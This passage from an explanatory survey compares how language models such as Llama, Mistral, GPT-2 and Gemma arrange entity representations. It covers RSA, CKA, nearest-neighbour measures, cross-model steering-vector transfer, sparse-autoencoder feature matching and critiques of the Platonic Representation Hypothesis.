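| Oklahoma | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 4) |
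| Bavaria | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | (3, 0) |
| Distance from Texas to Oklahoma | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distance from Oklahoma to Bavaria | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Distance from Texas to Bavaria | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees, so its distances are the same. Model C swaps Oklahoma and Bavaria, which puts Texas closer to Bavaria.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, ranks the distances in each model and correlates the two rankings. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

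ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of distances and d is the difference between a distance's rank in one model and its rank in the other. For models A and B every d is zero, so ρ = 1. For A and C the ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1, so ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works with dot products. We subtract the average vector from each entity's vector and make a table K of the dot products between every pair of entities, including each entity with itself. With L as the same table for the other model,

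CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²).

CKA is 1 for models A and B. For A and C it is 0.53, although the distances are in exactly the opposite order. This form of CKA can't go below zero, and with so few entities even a poor match can score well above zero.

A third measure, mutual nearest neighbours, looks only at the closest items. If N_A(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in model A, the score is the average over all items of

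|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

With k = 1, models A and B score 1. Models A and C score 0 because each of the three entities has a different nearest neighbour in A than in C.

Three entities are too few for a real test, since their three pairwise distances would fall in the same order in two unrelated models one time in six. A hundred entities give 4,950 distances.

### Named entities in Llama, Mistral and GPT-2

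*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models distinguish entities that share a name and group different names for the same entity. For example, "Georgia" can be a country or an American state, and "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are the same team. The study uses 164,516 sentences from ZELDA, a dataset that links each name to the entity it refers to. The sentences mention 7,877 entities, each at least five times.

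The words that show which Georgia is meant may come after the name, so the researchers entered each sentence twice in a row and took the hidden state at the last token of the name in the second copy.

They averaged the hidden states for each entity and assigned every mention to the nearest average, which divides the mentions into clusters. Purity is the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common entity, and inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that land in its own cluster. The F1 score combines them:

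F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity).

This score is misleading in high dimensions. Random vectors with 4,096 coordinates scored 0.99, because each vector contributes to its own entity's average and so is slightly closer to that average than to any other. With 20 coordinates, random vectors scored 0.01. Sakata and colleagues reduced every model's hidden states to 20 coordinates with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. Mistral still scored 0.90 and Llama 3 8B scored 0.91.

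The table shows F1 for names of varying difficulty. The first row covers names that several entities share, and the others cover entities with several names. FastText, a baseline, gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

| | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | FastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared names, best layer | 0.801 | 0.877 | 0.888 | 0.878 | 0.886 | 0.352 |
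| Several names, best layer | 0.663 | 0.818 | 0.839 | 0.833 | 0.826 | 0.611 |
| Several names, layer 1 | 0.574 | 0.473 | 0.506 | 0.737 | 0.693 | – |
| Several names, final layer | 0.645 | 0.635 | 0.655 | 0.665 | 0.662 | – |

Llama 3 and Mistral have nearly the same scores. Both group different names for the same entity best at layers 4 to 6, then gradually lose some of that grouping. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes with this grouping in later layers. After one layer, Llama 3 is much closer to Mistral than to Llama 2.

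The early peak is also close to layer 9, the average layer at which Biran and colleagues could first decode bridge entities in the 7B and 8B Llama models. The two studies measured different things, but both suggest that these models identify the entity a name refers to in roughly the first quarter of their layers.

Similar scores don't mean similar arrangements, because two models could both separate Texas from its neighbours while disagreeing about which states those neighbours are. The researchers tested this with RSA on 100,000 mentions, using layer 8 for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, layer 9 for Llama 2 13B and layer 6 for GPT-2. They defined the similarity of mentions i and j as

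1 − distance(i, j) / largest distance,

and correlated these values between models. Every pair of language models was more alike than the comparisons with FastText, and the similarity among the Llama and Mistral models was higher than in any comparison with GPT-2.

The result mostly reflects where the models place different entities relative to each other. If the 100,000 mentions were spread evenly over the 7,877 entities, only about one pair of mentions in 8,500 would involve the same entity twice. The labels that guided the reduction to 20 coordinates identify the entities but don't indicate which ones are alike, so they can't put Texas near Oklahoma on their own. However, the reduction discards most of each hidden state, so Llama and Mistral could still differ in the parts that have little to do with telling entities apart.

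GPT-2's lower similarity is harder to interpret because GPT-2 separates entities less well, and noise lowers a correlation even when two models have the same underlying arrangement. To check for noise, researchers could compare each model with itself using two separate sets of sentences. If GPT-2 matched itself only slightly better than it matched Mistral, noise would explain most of its lower similarity.

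There is some evidence that the arrangement affects what a model outputs, though only from Llama. Sakata and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B for facts about organisations, such as when each was founded, using different names for the same organisation. The most common answer made up 71% of responses on average for 20 organisations with similar names, but 39% for 20 with very different names. The researchers also inserted hidden states of mentions into Llama 2 13B and asked it which of two similar entities each referred to. The model was right up to about 74% of the time, against 50% by chance, but its accuracy correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well it separated an entity from others.

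### Do the arrangements match at the same depth?

A model rearranges its representations from layer to layer, so comparing two models at one layer could miss a match at another. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared every layer of each of 24 models with every layer of the other 23. Wolfram and Schein gave the models 2,048 web texts, took the hidden state at the last token of each text, and scored each pair of layers by mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10.

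One example text was about a series on climbing training. Layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared 7 of its 10 nearest neighbours, many of which ended by inviting the reader to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared 6 of 10, with no obvious common feature. Llama's layers 10 and 30 shared none, so for this text each had more neighbours in common with a Gemma layer than with the other Llama layer.

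For each pair of models, Wolfram and Schein tested whether layers at similar relative depths were more alike than other layers. Neighbouring layers within a model resemble each other, which can create a false pattern, so Wolfram and Schein compared each result with 100,000 versions in which they had shuffled blocks of layers. The pattern was statistically significant for every pair, with p-values of at most 0.005, or 0.015 with larger blocks. Their 24 models include nine Llamas and three models from Mistral AI, so the finding covers 27 pairs of Llama and Mistral models.

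In one of these pairs, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, the early layers correspond almost one to one, even though Llama has 80 layers and Mistral has 32. Many of Llama's middle layers correspond to only a few of Mistral's, and the late layers are all fairly similar to one another.

Relative depth could therefore mislead a comparison of these two models. If layer 8 of Mistral matches layer 8 of the 70B model, the matching layers have relative depths of 0.25 and 0.10. A researcher who looked for "Texas" at a relative depth of 0.25 in both models would compare layer 8 of Mistral with layer 20 of the 70B model, which may be at a later stage of processing. This is less of a problem for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which have the same number of layers.

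The choice of layers may also have contributed to GPT-2's low similarity in the entity study. Sakata and colleagues took hidden states from halfway through GPT-2, but from about a quarter of the way through Llama and Mistral. Wolfram and Schein's results suggest that comparing layers at different relative depths can make two models look less alike.

With random neighbours, the expected score would be about 0.005, and a score above 0.02 would be practically impossible. But agreement above chance may come from superficial features. Wolfram and Schein also tested random strings of letters, numbers and punctuation. Early and late layers agreed across models because they grouped strings that ended in the same characters, such as "Uc". The middle layers disagreed, and the match between similar depths disappeared.

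So the high scores on web text could partly reflect how the texts end. This study also compares whole texts, so it is weaker evidence about entities than the work on named mentions. The same method would work on two-hop prompts, using the hidden states at the city token. The prompts should differ only in the city, so that similarity between the models can't come just from some prompts sharing more wording than others.

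### Carrying a concept from one model to another

A similarity score doesn't show whether one model could use another's representation. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, tested this with steering vectors, which push a model's output towards a concept when added to its hidden states. Researchers can make such a vector by averaging the difference between hidden states for texts with and without the concept.

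To carry a vector from a source model to a target model, they gave both models the same texts. If A holds the source's hidden states, with one row for each text, and B holds the target's, they chose the matrix T that minimises

‖B − AT‖.

A source vector v then becomes vT in the target model. The study covered eleven concepts, such as fairness and fear, in chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B. It did not include Mistral or any named entities.

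The table shows the results of moving vectors from Llama 3.1 to Llama 2. The first two rows give the probability of the answer that fits the concept, and the last two give another model's rating of the text from 0 to 10.

| Concept | No vector | Llama 2's own vector | Map fitted on the same concept | Map fitted on another concept | No map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 63.80% | 91.20% | 91.41% | 83.96% | 56.01% |
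| Refusing requests | 74.24% | 88.71% | 88.48% | 85.45% | 44.61% |
| Happiness | 5.56 | 8.52 | 8.92 | 5.72 | – |
| Fear | 5.74 | 7.26 | 7.96 | 5.58 | – |

Adding Llama 3.1's vector directly to Llama 2 made the intended answer less likely, as we would expect for models with unrelated coordinates. Converting the vector first, using a map fitted on the same concept, made it work as well as Llama 2's own.

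However, that success could occur no matter how differently the two models arrange their concepts. With fewer than 4,096 texts, a map between 4,096 coordinates usually has enough free parameters to reproduce every hidden state in B exactly. For the first two concepts, the steering vector is an average of differences between these same hidden states, so the mapped vector would then be identical to Llama 2's own vector.

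A map fitted on another concept is a much better test, and its results are mixed. From Llama 3.1 to Llama 2, it worked well for accepting correction and refusing requests, but had almost no effect on happiness or fear. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the happiness rating rose from 5.51 to 6.68, compared with 8.74 for Llama 3.1's own vector. The fear rating rose from 4.86 to 7.08, compared with 9.28. Huang and colleagues conclude that one linear map serves many concepts. Their figures support this for some concepts, but for others the map loses much of the effect.

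A linear map is also a looser standard than RSA because it can stretch some directions and shrink others. In the three-entity example, a linear map turns model A's arrangement exactly into model C's, even though the distances between entities have opposite rankings in the two models. A linear map is evidence of a shared arrangement only if it also works for entities that weren't used to fit it.

Researchers could fit a map from Llama's representations to Mistral's on thousands of places and companies, leaving out all American states and their cities. They could then subtract Llama's representation of Texas from its representation of California, use the map to convert the difference, and add the result to Mistral's representation at "Dallas". If Mistral then output "Sacramento", the two models would share a relation between states, and Mistral could use it to produce an answer.

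### Matching features

Another approach starts from the pieces that make up a hidden state. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a hidden state x from a few active features, out of tens of thousands:

x ≈ W′σ(Wx + b).

W and b determine which features are active, σ sets most of them to zero, and each column of W′ is the direction of one feature. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) matched features in one model with features in another that were active on the same tokens, then compared how the two sets of directions were arranged.

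They used RSA and SVCCA, a more lenient measure that keeps the strongest directions in each set and finds the combinations that correlate best. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA gave only 0.195, though random pairings scored close to zero. The two models may therefore share the main directions of variation but differ in many of the distances between features.

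Features for countries are the closest to the entities in question. In two Pythia models, 32 pairs of country features had an SVCCA score of 0.72, against 0.14 when Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs. In Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, 21 pairs scored 0.39, against 0.17 when shuffled, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few features, chance alone produces fairly high scores.

The method matches features token by token, so it works only for models with the same tokenizer and can't directly compare Llama 3 and Mistral. For Llama, the researchers compared Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B at layer 25 and got an SVCCA score of just 0.3. That score covers only 7% of the Llama 3.1 features, because the researchers had first removed those that lacked a clear partner or responded mainly to punctuation and spaces.

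The score is surprisingly low for such closely related models, perhaps partly because the two autoencoders differed in size and type. Lan and colleagues also note that separately trained autoencoders learn many features that the others do not. A similar score for Llama and Mistral would therefore be weak evidence that the two families differ.

One match covers both families. Lan and colleagues cite earlier work that found features for the months arranged in a circle, with December next to January, in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. But months are an easy case because text often mentions them in order, and companies have no comparable sequence.

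### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a general explanation for results like these, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, neural networks trained on different data, even different kinds such as text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Texts and images correspond to those shadows.

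Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared the models' representations by mutual nearest neighbours, which measures how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours two models share. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models.

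Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two distortions in comparisons of models' hidden states. The score that unrelated models would get by chance depends on the width of their hidden states. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs to choose from. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B have 1,024 pairs, while GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B have 384.

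After correcting for both, Gröger and colleagues found little evidence that models share a global arrangement, but the agreement on near neighbours remained. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

The distortions probably had little effect on the comparison of named entities. Sakata and colleagues reduced every model to 20 coordinates before running RSA and chose each layer for how well it separated entities rather than how well it matched another model.

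*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also challenged the evidence about near neighbours. With only 1,024 captions to choose from, an item's ten nearest neighbours may have little in common with it, and two models can share neighbours because nothing closer is available. With 15 million candidates, agreement between a language model and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Models could still match on a broad category, such as cars, while differing on which cars were most similar to the one pictured.

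Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data did much better, still scoring between 0.35 and 0.62 with a million or more candidates. One of these pairs was a 3B and a 13B version of OpenLlama, an open reproduction of the first LLaMA, so this result doesn't show how well models from two different families would do.

Koepke and colleagues did compare language models across families. They wrote detailed captions for photographs with the help of a language model, then used RSA to compare how models arranged photographs of the same type of object. The arrangements from six language models correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. This is the strongest sign that language models from different developers can share fine distinctions as well as broad categories. However, the captions described ordinary objects and included all the relevant details, so the models did not have to recall facts such as which state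 a city is in.

The result also depends on the measure. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of the agreement between vision models when measured with CKA, but only 51% to 58% with RSA. In their data, three directions of variation accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. Two models that both separated people, places and companies could therefore have a high CKA score even if they placed different states close together. A comparison of Llama and Mistral should report RSA or nearest neighbours within a single category, such as American states.

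Two models can also agree on which items are close without agreeing on how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) required models to match on the cosine similarity of related items as well as on which items were related. At a strict tolerance of 0.01, only about 5% of the agreement remained, both for near neighbours and for a global skeleton of links. These comparisons involved vision models, and two language models might agree more closely. The RSA result for Llama and Mistral can't show whether they do, because Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the distances.

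### Why would separately trained models agree?

Similar architecture seems neither necessary nor sufficient for models to arrange entities similarly. Falcon Mamba has no attention layers, but in Wolfram and Schein's comparison of 24 models, its layers still matched those of the other models at similar depths. GPT-2 has the same kinds of layers as Llama and Mistral, but its arrangement of entities is less like theirs. It is also smaller, older and trained on different text, so we can't tell which of these differences matters.

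Shared training text is harder to rule out as an explanation. If both models were trained on the same Wikipedia articles about Texas and Oklahoma, they could both have learned from them that the states are similar. FastText was also trained on Wikipedia, along with other web pages and news, yet its arrangement was less like those of the language models. Similar text alone therefore doesn't guarantee a close match. But FastText is too simple to distinguish Georgia the state from Georgia the country, so it can't show how much shared text contributes to the match between models that can.

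The structure of the world could produce the same agreement without any shared documents. Texas borders Oklahoma, so any large collection of English text will probably mention them together. A language model learns about the world only through text, so it is hard to tell these two explanations apart by studying language models alone.

Vision models are a useful comparison because they learn about the same world from different data. If the world alone determined how models arrange things, vision and language models should agree about as well as two language models do. Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models agree on broad categories but much less on finer distinctions, and that longer captions stopped improving agreement beyond 100 to 250 words. The extra agreement among language models probably comes from something else they share, such as their training text or the task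 of predicting the next word. Text may also describe aspects of the world that images don't show, such as which company owns a brand.

Wolfram and Schein gave one model passages from English books and another model the German translations. Layers at similar depths still matched, but less closely than when both models read the same text. This drop suggests that a good part of the usual agreement depends on wording. The remaining match can't come from identical sentences, though some of it may come from names and numbers, which often look the same in both languages.

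All three causes probably contribute for Llama and Mistral, but the published comparisons can't separate their effects, mainly because Mistral's training data is undisclosed. A cleaner experiment would be to train two models of the same design on separate collections of text about the same places, then two more on a single collection with different random starting weights. If the first pair arranged the places as similarly as the second, similar arrangements would not require shared documents.
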